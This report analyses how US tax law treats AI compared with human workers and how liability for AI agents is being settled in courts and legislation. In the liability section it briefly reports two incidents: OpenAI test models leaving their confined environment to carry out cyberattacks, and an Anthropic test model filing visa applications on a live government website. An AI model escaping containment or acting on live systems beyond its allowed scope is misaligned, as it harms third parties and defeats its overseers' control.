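In one model, the best tax system that raises the same revenue as the current one would tax labor at about 18% and capital at about 27%. Moving to it would raise employment by 4.02% and labor's share of income by 0.78 percentage points, and companies would automate 4.1% fewer tasks. Welfare would rise by much less, equivalent to 0.38% more consumption, partly because people who work more give up time they value.

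If Congress left labor and capital taxes unchanged, the model supports a separate automation tax of 10.15%, so that companies replace a worker only when the machine is cheaper by more than that. This would raise employment by 1.14%. Unlike a general tax on capital, the automation tax would not apply to machines doing tasks they clearly do better than people.

These predictions come from a model and depend heavily on how much less people would save if taxes on capital rose. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a 10% rise in the after-tax return increases the supply of capital by 6.5%, an estimate based largely on wealth-tax changes in Denmark, the Netherlands and Catalonia. In many economic models, the response is far stronger, and the best tax on capital then falls toward zero.

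The paper also cites a study by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, which compared American counties whose industries gained a lot from bonus depreciation with counties whose industries gained little. Employment grew 2% more in the first group, and wages did not change. Some of those jobs may have moved from other counties, and the tax break covered tools that help workers as well as machines that replace them. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that making equipment cheaper has mostly destroyed jobs.

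### Equal treatment, compared with what?

Garrett Watson of the Tax Foundation replied to the three economists in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*. He cites a study of 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 in which industrial robots raised productivity and wages without reducing total hours of work, although low-skilled workers may have lost out. He also argues that full expensing, which lets a company deduct the cost of a machine at once, is fair. Companies already deduct wages as soon as they pay them, so full expensing treats the two alike.

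Full expensing cancels the corporate tax on an ordinary return. Suppose a company buys $100 of equipment and deducts it immediately. The deduction saves $21 in tax, so the company has put in only $79. A year later the equipment brings in $107. The company pays 21% of that in tax and keeps $84.53, exactly 7% more than $79. The government has in effect paid 21% of the cost and taken 21% of the proceeds. If the equipment had brought in $150, the government would have come out $9.03 ahead in next year's money, which is 21% of the $43 above the ordinary return. Watson wants the tax to work this way, falling only on profits above the return an investment needs to break even.

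Michel (2026), in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, takes the same side for the Cato Institute and calls expensing "equal treatment, not a handout". He adds that capital is not undertaxed, because labor and capital both face top federal rates of about 40%. The figure for capital combines two taxes on the same profit. The company pays 21%, and a rich shareholder then pays up to 23.8% on what is left.

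Michel's 40% and Acemoglu and colleagues' 5% can both be right, because they describe different investments. The 40% applies to a very profitable project whose owners hold their shares in taxable accounts, while the 5% applies to a machine that barely breaks even, bought by a company with an average mix of taxable and untaxed shareholders. American households directly held only about 37% of corporate shares in 2018, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the rest bore no second tax. A company deciding whether to buy a machine that would barely break even faces a rate much closer to 5%.

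Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University, questioned the comparison shortly before Acemoglu and colleagues published theirs. Hemel (2020), in *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?*, argues that any claim of bias assumes a baseline. American law favors capital compared with an income tax, which is supposed to reach both wages and the return on savings, but it is too hard on capital compared with a consumption tax, which taxes income only when people spend it and exempts the ordinary return on savings. Hemel favors neither a robot tax nor the present code, and thinks the case for taxing capital income should rest on something firmer than the claim that the code favors robots.

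Acemoglu and colleagues avoid Hemel's choice by asking which taxes would leave people best off, so the dispute becomes how strongly savings respond to tax. For an employer, the useful comparison is between the taxes on each way of getting the job done. Full expensing removes the corporate tax from the cost of a machine, and the deduction for wages removes it from the cost of a worker, so Watson and Michel are right that the corporate tax is neutral between them. But the employer still pays payroll tax on the worker.

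### A clerk and a subscription

The comparison is simple for an AI subscription because the employer buys no equipment. A clerk who earns $60,000 costs the employer $64,590, including $4,590 for the employer's 7.65% share of payroll tax. A subscription that did the same work for $64,590 would bring the same deduction, so either would cost the company $51,026 after corporate tax. The only direct tax difference between them is the payroll tax.

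That gap may be twice the employer's share, because the clerk also pays 7.65% and keeps $55,410 before income tax. If payroll tax disappeared, competition for jobs might let the employer hire the same clerk for close to $55,410. The gap would then be the full $9,180, or 15.3% of salary, between what the employer pays now and what the clerk receives. The 7.65% figure is right for an employer comparing bills this year, but about 15% is the better estimate once wages have had time to adjust.

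Neither number includes the payroll tax on the AI provider's own staff, and Hemel notes that engineers often pay higher rates than the workers their machines may replace. If a third of the subscription's price went to wages subject to the full payroll tax, a 15% gap would shrink to about 10%. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because the largest part of the payroll tax stops at a salary cap ($128,400 in 2018) that many AI engineers exceed, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan, where workers don't pay American payroll tax. The engineers' higher income tax supports Hemel's point, although the clerk pays income tax too.

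### The owner of the chips

The taxes on whoever owns the chips behind the subscription affect its price. Acemoglu and colleagues use a rental-cost formula that goes back to 1967 work by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson. In it, r is the yearly return that investors require, d is the share of its value that a chip loses in a year, t is the corporate tax rate, and z is the present value of the tax deductions that come with a dollar of chips.

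A dollar of chips costs the owner only 1 − tz, because the deductions save tz in tax. Each year the owner has to earn a return of r on that outlay and make good the lost value d, and each dollar of replacement chips brings deductions of its own and so also costs 1 − tz. The owner keeps 1 − t of every dollar of rent. The yearly rent c must therefore satisfy c(1 − t) = (r + d)(1 − tz), which gives

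c = (r + d)(1 − tz) / (1 − t)

If the owner deducts the whole price at once, z is 1 and the tax terms cancel, leaving c = r + d. Without bonus depreciation, the owner deducts computer equipment on a five-year schedule, which covers six tax years because the tax rules treat the purchase as made in the middle of the first. The table shows the present value of the deductions on $100 of chips, discounted at 7%.

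| Tax year | Deduction | Value at the time of purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 2 | $32.00 | $29.91 |
| 3 | $19.20 | $16.77 |
| 4 | $11.52 | $9.40 |
| 5 | $11.52 | $8.79 |
| 6 | $5.76 | $4.11 |
| Total | $100.00 | $88.98 |

With z at 0.89 and t at 21%, the factor (1 − tz)/(1 − t) is 1.029. Full expensing lowers it to 1, which cuts the cost of using a chip by about 3%. If a $30,000 chip loses 30% of its value a year, the owner has to charge $11,425 a year under the five-year schedule and $11,100 under full expensing.

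The saving grows if investors demand a higher return, because later deductions are then worth less to them. At a required return of 15%, the saving is about 5%. Borrowing increases it further, because the owner can also deduct interest, up to a limit. An owner who financed the $30,000 chip entirely with debt at 7% would need about $10,660 a year, less than with no corporate tax.

Three percent seems small beside the tax breaks in the news. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, cites a count of $75 billion in federal tax breaks for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia in 2025. But much of the benefit of expensing is a delay in paying tax. A company that buys $100 billion of chips saves $21 billion in tax that year with full expensing and $4.2 billion with the five-year schedule, a difference of $16.8 billion. Because full expensing uses up deductions the company would otherwise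 have taken later, its lasting gain is $2.3 billion. As long as its purchases keep growing, new deductions can hold its tax bill down for many years, much like an interest-free loan that it keeps renewing.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wants Congress to repeal expensing for data centers, which the tax law of July 4, 2025, now allows. Congress introduced bonus depreciation as a temporary measure in 2002, at 30%, and raised it to 100% for 2018 through 2022, after which it was to fall by 20 points a year and disappear in 2027. The 2025 law restored the 100% rate, with no end date, for equipment that businesses acquired after January 19 of that year. Chips that enter use in 2027 or later are about 3% cheaper to own than they would have been under the old schedule.

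Making bonus depreciation permanent also changes when companies buy. A tax break with an expiry date gives them a reason to hurry, and some economists think this explains the strong response to earlier rounds. The Congressional Budget Office had left bonus depreciation out of its tax rate estimates because Congress might not renew it, a reason that no longer applies.

### State taxes

State sales tax exemptions can matter more to a chip owner than bonus depreciation does. Many states exempt data-center equipment from sales tax. At a rate of 8%, the exemption saves $2,400 on a $30,000 chip, or 7.4% of the price with tax, and the owner saves again with each replacement. Some states and localities also reduce data centers' property taxes.

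Whether the sales-tax exemption is a favor again depends on the baseline. Most states also exempt factory machinery, on the theory that sales tax should fall on shoppers and not on the businesses that supply them. A shop that buys cash registers usually pays the tax, so the exemption treats data centers better than most shops but no better than most factories. The Tax Foundation describes data centers as heavily taxed and as large contributors to local budgets. Michel defends expensing but would abolish the property-tax reductions, cash grants and other help for data centers. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Michel's colleague Scott Lincicome predicts companies would build the centers without this help.

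Sales tax can also work against AI. No state charges it on the wages an employer pays, but some, including New York and Texas, tax many kinds of online software. If the clerk's employer paid 8% sales tax on a $60,000 AI subscription, the AI would cost $64,800, or $210 more than the clerk. The sales tax would cancel the federal gap, at least in the employer's own costs.

Whether a state taxes an AI subscription depends on how the state classifies it. According to an analysis on TaxProf Blog, customers often receive no copy of the model or its software, so the classification depends on what rights and services they have bought. A state might treat the purchase as software, data processing or an untaxed service, and two states could tax the same contract differently.

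Some conservatives want to ban taxes that single out AI. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* discusses model language from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative state legislators, that would stop local governments from placing "discriminatory taxes" on AI use and urge Congress to ban federal ones. The language resembles the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred discriminatory taxes on online sales. The model language also calls for neutrality between AI-based services and others, which a state would violate by taxing an AI bookkeeper but not a human one. But a ban on discriminatory AI taxes would not change the payroll tax, which falls only on the human.

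### What the gap is worth in time

A lighter tax on AI brings forward the switch from a worker to AI by ln(1 + w) / g years, where w is the proportional difference in cost and g is the annual rate at which AI is getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, which makes g equal to ln 13, or 2.565. A payroll-tax gap of 15% then brings the switch forward by ln(1.15) / 2.565 = 0.054 years, about three weeks.

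The table applies the same calculation to the other rules and adds a much slower fall in cost for comparison. The equipment figures are upper limits because they assume that chips are the whole cost of the AI service and that the owner passes on all the savings.

| Rule | Difference in cost | Time gained if cost falls 13-fold a year | Time gained if cost falls 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax on workers, both halves | 15% | 20 days | 2.8 years |
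| State sales-tax exemption for servers | 8% | 11 days | 1.5 years |
| Full expensing of chips | 3% | 4 days | 7 months |

The 13-fold column is a poor guide to most office work. It describes the price of a fixed level of performance, so an employer who always needs the newest model will see prices fall more slowly. It also leaves out integration, checking and insurance, which get cheaper much more slowly than the model. If the AI service is a tenth of the total cost and everything else gets 5% cheaper a year, the total takes about eleven months to fall enough to cancel a 15% gap. Once the service is nearly free, the second column applies and cancelling the gap takes almost three years.

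Supervision slows the fall in cost and also narrows the tax gap, because the employer pays payroll tax on the wages of the people who check the AI's work. If staff pay is half the cost of the automated process, a 15% tax on wages raises that cost by 7.5% and the cost of the old process by 15%. The tax therefore raises the cost of the old process by about 7% relative to the automated one, which equals 16 months of cost decline at 5% a year.

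The payroll-tax rate has been 15.3% since 1990, long before AI could do office work. By the same reasoning as for the sales-tax exemption, a tax gap that existed from the start makes each job loss come earlier but does not bunch the losses together. A new tax on AI or a sudden cut in payroll tax would postpone the switches from workers to AI that were about to happen.

### Bills in Congress

Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), H.R. 10044, would tax AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was more, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Tokens are the small units of text or data in which AI companies measure and price use. These rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or lower and would rise with unemployment above that. The revenue tax would normally be higher. The token tax would exceed it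 only if a company's tokens were worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue, as might happen if it gave much of its service away.

The opening rate of 3% would offset only about two-fifths of the employer's share of payroll tax, or one-fifth of the full payroll tax. If the cost of AI falls 13-fold a year, the tax would delay a switch from a worker to AI by about four days. Rep. Greg Casar's office says only that the tax would be "helping to cancel out" the break for automation. The idea has some support in the industry. Osmonbekov reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use.

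The bill has a different rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The company using the model would owe the tax, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. This rule targets displacement more directly than the rest of the bill, but it may be the hardest to enforce, because a company that stops replacing clerks who leave is harder to identify than one that dismisses 50 of them.

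Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, warn that any fixed tax policy toward AI is fragile, because nobody yet knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or make them more productive. A tax that helps workers in the first case would hurt them in the second. Tying the rate to unemployment is a sensible but crude response to that uncertainty, because a banking crisis could raise the tax while a slow decline in clerks' wages might not affect it.

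Other bills focus on the buildings and equipment. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, S. 5054, would end bonus depreciation for AI data centers. According to the Tax Foundation's *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, the bill covers centers that devote at least 20% of their use to AI, except those with high ratings for energy and environmental efficiency. The analysis estimates that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or $18.2 billion after allowing for slower growth.

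The government would collect $6.9 billion more than under current law in 2027, but less from 2034 on, as companies took the deductions they had been made to postpone. The ten-year total could range from $17.5 billion to about $46.5 billion, depending on how many data centers qualify.

Lautz and colleagues warn that the bill could drive AI investment overseas, but they estimate a long-run loss of less than 0.05% of GDP. That is consistent with the bill raising the cost of using chips by about 3%, an increase that would also do little to slow AI.

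Senator Ron Wyden would go further. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* would deny new data centers bonus depreciation and the tax preferences for investment in poor areas and for real-estate trusts. It would also tax data-center operators' gross receipts at a "low single-digit rate". The staff argue that companies already spending roughly $700 billion a year on data centers don't need incentives to build them. If that is true, removing the incentives would raise money without slowing construction, so the plan would help pay for aid to displaced workers but wouldn't protect their jobs.

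A tax on receipts is hard to apply to companies that run AI on their own machines, since they sell nothing that the government could tax. The staff would have the largest operators and customers calculate a minimum figure from what the data center costs to run, plus a markup. The staff leave data centers abroad, which are harder to tax, for further study, although they would already tax services that data centers in space sell to American customers.

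Lautz and colleagues mainly object that a small tax on receipts can be a large tax on profit. A 4% tax on receipts takes 40% of the profit of a company that earns $10 on every $100 of sales, and twice the profit of one that earns $2. The biggest cloud companies have wide margins and could easily pay, but a newer rival that rents out chips on thin margins might not be able to. The staff would exempt small local operators unless they sell to a giant company.

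Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a simpler tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy. The tax on a chip that draws 1.3 kilowatts around the clock, including cooling, would be about $114 a year, or about 1% of the yearly rent for the $30,000 chip.

### Taxing services or taxing investment

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, point out that an AI tax cannot both sharply reduce the use of AI and raise a lot of money, as its supporters want, because reducing use leaves little to tax. They would rather tax income from capital in general, since much of the gain from AI is likely to go there.

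Ramzanali warns that a shift from wages to profits would shrink federal revenue, about three-quarters of which comes from taxes on labor. Gordon and Patel question whether automation would harm federal finances, citing a study by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner in which AI reduces projected federal debt in every scenario, by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP over three decades. The reduction is largest when workers lose jobs and the gains go to people with the highest incomes, because total income grows enough to make up for the lighter tax on capital. In all the scenarios, debt still ends up higher relative to GDP than it is now.

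Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, would tax AI when people consume it, not when companies use it in production. Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at Anthropic, and he and Lockwood say Anthropic had no input into their analysis. They build on a standard result in tax theory, that taxes should not distort how businesses produce. A tax on computing power raises the cost of designing drugs, checking bridges and running warehouses, and each company that pays it passes some of it on to the next. A tax on what households buy can raise the same money without changing how companies produce.

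Korinek and Lockwood would therefore allow a token tax only on non-business use, such as personal subscriptions, and collect it through ordinary sales taxes. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, observes that a token tax with a business exemption is simply a sales tax on AI services. Korinek and Lockwood would probably agree, since they present it as a way of taxing consumption. They reserve taxes on computing power and robots for a much later stage, when autonomous AI systems might absorb a large share of economic output and human spending would no longer be an adequate tax base. For that stage, a simple version of their model suggests an annual tax of about 4% on AI capital.

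Because Korinek and Lockwood's plan has a business exemption, an employer who replaced the clerk with AI would owe nothing under it. The plan would therefore neither close the payroll-tax gap nor slow the switch to AI. Acemoglu and colleagues accept the same theory but conclude that, when taxes on labor are already too high and Congress will not lower them, discouraging the least useful automation is better than doing nothing.

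Congress could also narrow the gap by cutting taxes on labor. Acemoglu and colleagues find that such cuts would have raised employment much more than the capital tax cuts made between 2000 and 2018. Michel, who disagrees with them about almost everything else, also wants lower payroll taxes, paired with spending cuts, and would tax AI fortunes when their owners spend them. Replacing payroll tax with a consumption tax would narrow the gap because people who live on profits and savings would pay it too, so the rate could be lower. Some gap would remain because the clerk would pay the new tax on everything she bought and would want higher wages to cover it.

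## Who answers for what an AI agent does

The clerk and the AI service also differ in what happens after a mistake. If a clerk carelessly cancels a customer's order, the customer can usually recover the loss from the clerk's employer, even if the employer hired and supervised the clerk well. That rule is a fair baseline for judging whether liability law favors AI. If the victim of the same mistake by an AI agent recovers less, the company using the agent has a carve-out.

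An AI agent usually involves a developer, a deployer, a host (often a cloud company) that runs the model, and a user who gives the agent its task. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* notes that a court could divide responsibility among all of them. Sometimes one company fills every role, though most harm done by agents will involve more parties. In July 2026 two OpenAI models left the confined environment where the company was testing them and carried out cyberattacks, as eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) recounts. OpenAI had no separate deployer or customer to blame.

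### Agents in the legal sense

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. Contracts the agent makes with the principal's authority bind the principal, and an employer is liable for torts (wrongs a victim can sue over) that its employees commit in the course of their work.

The contract half of these rules applies well to software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, treats an automated program as a tool of whoever uses it. Two programs can form a contract even if no human reviews the deal. If a retailer's purchasing agent orders 10,000 lamps instead of 100, the retailer has probably bought 10,000 lamps. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's automated system can sometimes undo it if the system gave no chance to correct it. Courts have not settled whether that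 protection covers a mistake by the individual's own AI agent.

The tort rules fit AI agents badly. An employer's vicarious liability depends on the employee having committed a tort, and software has no legal duties to breach, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out. Under present law, someone harmed by an AI agent therefore has to show that some person or company was at fault, while the victim of a careless clerk only has to show that the clerk was careless. Some scholars would have courts treat the software as if it were an employee. The Institute prefers to give AI agents duties of their own, so that a court could ask directly whether the agent broke one.

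In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held an airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow refunds after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

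The tribunal found the airline itself careless, so it did not have to decide whether software can commit a tort. The decision binds no other court, but its reasoning is hard to argue against when a company puts a chatbot on its own website and gives customers no reason to doubt the chatbot's answers.

A supplier can also be liable for what its software does on a customer's behalf. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges in *Mobley v. Workday* that employers using Workday's screening software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Federal job discrimination laws define an "employer" to include the employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be such an agent because employers had allegedly delegated to it the traditional hiring task of rejecting candidates. She distinguished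 this from selling a spreadsheet that an employer uses to apply its own criteria. In May 2025 she provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join Mobley's age-discrimination claim.

Workday denies that its software discriminates, and these rulings decided only that the claims could proceed. They depend on the wording of discrimination statutes, so they would not help someone whose travel agent software booked the wrong flight. Still, under this reasoning a supplier's exposure to liability grows as its software takes over more of the decision.

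### Negligence, defects and contracts

Outside such statutes, most victims have to prove negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. A victim would then have to show that the company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model, which is difficult while people still disagree about what a careful AI company does. Anat Lior of Drexel University answered that a court need not understand how a model works. If an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. That inference is harder when an agent picks one supplier over another, because the agent hasn't broken such an obvious rule.

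The Trump administration is relying on this unsettled law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's former AI adviser David Sacks have argued that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility.

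Under product liability, a victim does not have to prove carelessness, but the doctrine has three limits in most American states. Courts have often classed software as a service or as information, not as a product. Many courts also test a design by asking whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which comes close to asking whether the maker was careless. Product liability also generally covers only injuries and damaged property, so a traveler like Moffatt, who only overpaid for a ticket, could not sue under it.

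Contracts then move much of the remaining risk to the deployer. AI providers commonly cap their liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If a retailer pays $24,000 a year for an agent that mistakenly refunds $500,000 to shoppers, the retailer can recover at most $24,000 from the provider under such a cap. A provider may also require the deployer to reimburse it for lawsuits arising from the deployer's use of the model. People outside the contract can still sue the provider because they never agreed to the cap, but the deployer may end up paying the award. A large bank can negotiate better terms, but a shop that signs up online usually cannot.

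### Section 230 and text that a machine writes

Section 230 protects an online service only for information that someone else provided. The statute treats anyone responsible for creating information "in whole or in part" as its provider. When a chatbot composes an answer, its developer seems to fit that description. During a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written text falls outside the protection, though the Court did not decide the point.

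*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is often cited for the same point, but the court did not decide it either. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app, and Google, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case mainly on free-speech grounds and did not rely on Section 230. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let product liability claims proceed where they were about the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

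*Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) addressed Section 230. The plaintiffs had lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram, and they alleged that the scammers had used Meta's AI tools to write and illustrate the ads. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the claims. He reasoned that the scammers had supplied the idea, but if Meta's tools produced the words, the words were Meta's creation.

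On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads. Section 230 applied because the scammers had created everything false in the ads. Under the two rulings, a company is protected when its software chooses who sees an ad but may lose protection when the software writes it.

In *Bouck*, Meta also said that automated tools had reviewed the ads, so no employee had noticed that they looked fraudulent. Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use those tools and couldn't plead ignorance on the ground that software had done the reviewing. The blog criticizes him for passing too quickly over what it means for a machine to know something. The criticism is fair, since a company that screens millions of ads a day cannot have people read them all. But his reasoning resembles the tribunal's in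 *Moffatt*, and if other courts adopt it, a deployer could not use an agent to avoid knowing what it would otherwise have known.

The plaintiffs still lost, because of the same argument that had overcome Section 230. In June Seeborg ruled that if Meta had helped write the ads, the case was really about false statements that led people to buy securities, and a 1998 federal law bars state-law suits of that kind. A second judge dismissed two similar cases on the same ground in July. Other courts can still adopt Seeborg's March reasoning, but none has to.

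The law is still unsettled. An AI search tool that reproduces a newspaper's false sentence word for word has a better claim to protection under Section 230 than one that invents the sentence, and a summary falls somewhere between them. Defendants can also point to the statute's definition of covered software, which includes tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". A developer might still win under the First Amendment if a higher court decides that a chatbot's output is speech. For agents, though, Section 230 may often be irrelevant, because deleting a file or canceling a booking is an act, and a claim over it resembles the claim that Amazon sold an exploding battery more than a claim over a listing.

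### New rules in California, Europe and Colorado

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new liability, and the victim must still prove the rest of the case. A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its conduct didn't cause the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault. Had it applied in *Moffatt*, AB 316 would have ruled out the argument the tribunal found remarkable, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but not the argument over reasonable care.

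The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, for products that reach the market after that date. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect, or a link between defect and harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is probably right. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to escape liability.

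If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative or, if there is neither, against the warehouse company that handled the goods. Under such a rule, the toddler's parents in *McMillan* would have had a better claim against Amazon than the Texas Supreme Court allowed them.

The directive covers a narrow range of losses, however. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use purely for work, or the loss of private data. Moffatt therefore could not have recovered his fare under it. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any business.

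The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. A business harmed by an AI agent must therefore rely on the fault rules of whichever country's law applies. The directive was never in force, so its withdrawal spared companies a burden they had expected but did not loosen existing law, although people describe it that way.

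In 2024 Colorado passed an act requiring developers and deployers of AI used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A company that followed the act's procedures would have been presumed to have taken such care, which is a mild safe harbor. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, and in 2026 it replaced the act with a narrower one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new act relies mainly on notices and explanations to the people affected instead of a general duty of care. Only the state attorney general could have enforced the original duty, which limits the change's effect on victims. Mobley's claims rest on federal law and would have been the same under either version.

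### Immunity for companies that disclose

Several proposals would give developers legal protection in exchange for openness or outside checks. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), the research and advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this approach the carrot and ordinary lawsuits the stick.

The most specific proposal is the *RISE Act of 2025*, which U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for its AI product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. A learned professional is a government-licensed person, such as a doctor or lawyer, who has a duty of care to clients and exercises independent judgment.

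To qualify, a developer must publish a model card, a model specification and clear documentation for professionals before deployment, and keep all three up to date. The model card describes the training data, tests, performance and known limitations. The specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including those users don't normally see. The documentation explains how the product fails and where it is suitable. The developer may redact parts of the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.

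The immunity doesn't cover recklessness or willful misconduct. A developer that discovers a serious new failure on March 1 has until March 31 to update its documents. If it misses that deadline, it loses protection for later harm that results from not updating them. People could still bring state claims over fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

An accountant's AI tool might omit a deduction and cost a client $20,000. Today the client could sue the accountant and perhaps the developer. Under the RISE Act, only the accountant could be liable, and if the accountant had read the documentation and used the tool carefully, the client might recover nothing. The bill's supporters can argue that the accountant is best placed to catch the error and would know the tool's weak points from the documentation. That argument is more convincing for one tax return than for an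 agent that files thousands overnight. Neither the developer's immunity nor its conditions depend on how many errors the product makes. The bill went to the Commerce Committee but had not become law by December 1, 2025, the start date written into it.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have rewarded certification instead of disclosure. In an early version, the state attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could have used its model's certification as a defense. Certifiers could raise their standards as models change, but developers would have reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The legislature did not pass the bill in its 2025 session.

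The White House has taken a similar approach to incident reports. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. The government processed none of them, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). On October 9 President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents at once and repair the harm, and threatened unspecified consequences for delay.

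In mid-November the task force changed its approach, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the AI software company Emergent. It advised federal agencies to explicitly limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer, for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Officials worried that the old enforcement standards discouraged companies from sharing information. Each agency decides whether and when to follow the advice, which concerns penalties from regulators and wouldn't stop a victim from suing. Companies might still hesitate to report, because a report that earns leniency from a regulator could become evidence in a private lawsuit. Two weeks later, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

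### Overriding the states

Congress could also loosen liability by overriding state laws with federal law, which is called preemption. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president's order cannot by itself cancel a state statute.

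On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws related to AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026). In return, large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). The line between developing and using AI would matter a great deal in court. Read broadly, the draft might have blocked AB 316 for developers while leaving it in force against deployers, who have less control over how a model behaves.

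Many observers thought the draft was unlikely to pass the House, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the part on audits and transparency as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Another draft, the Trump America AI Act of March 2026, would partly preempt state law but expand liability. It would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, and it would let states give greater protection. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says that general state consumer-protection laws might not be preempted.

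By December the mood in Congress had shifted. The newsletter Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), compared the three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, including Trahan's revised bill, and found that none would override stronger state laws. None had become law.

### Bills that would make developers pay

One of those three, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, Transformer reports. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

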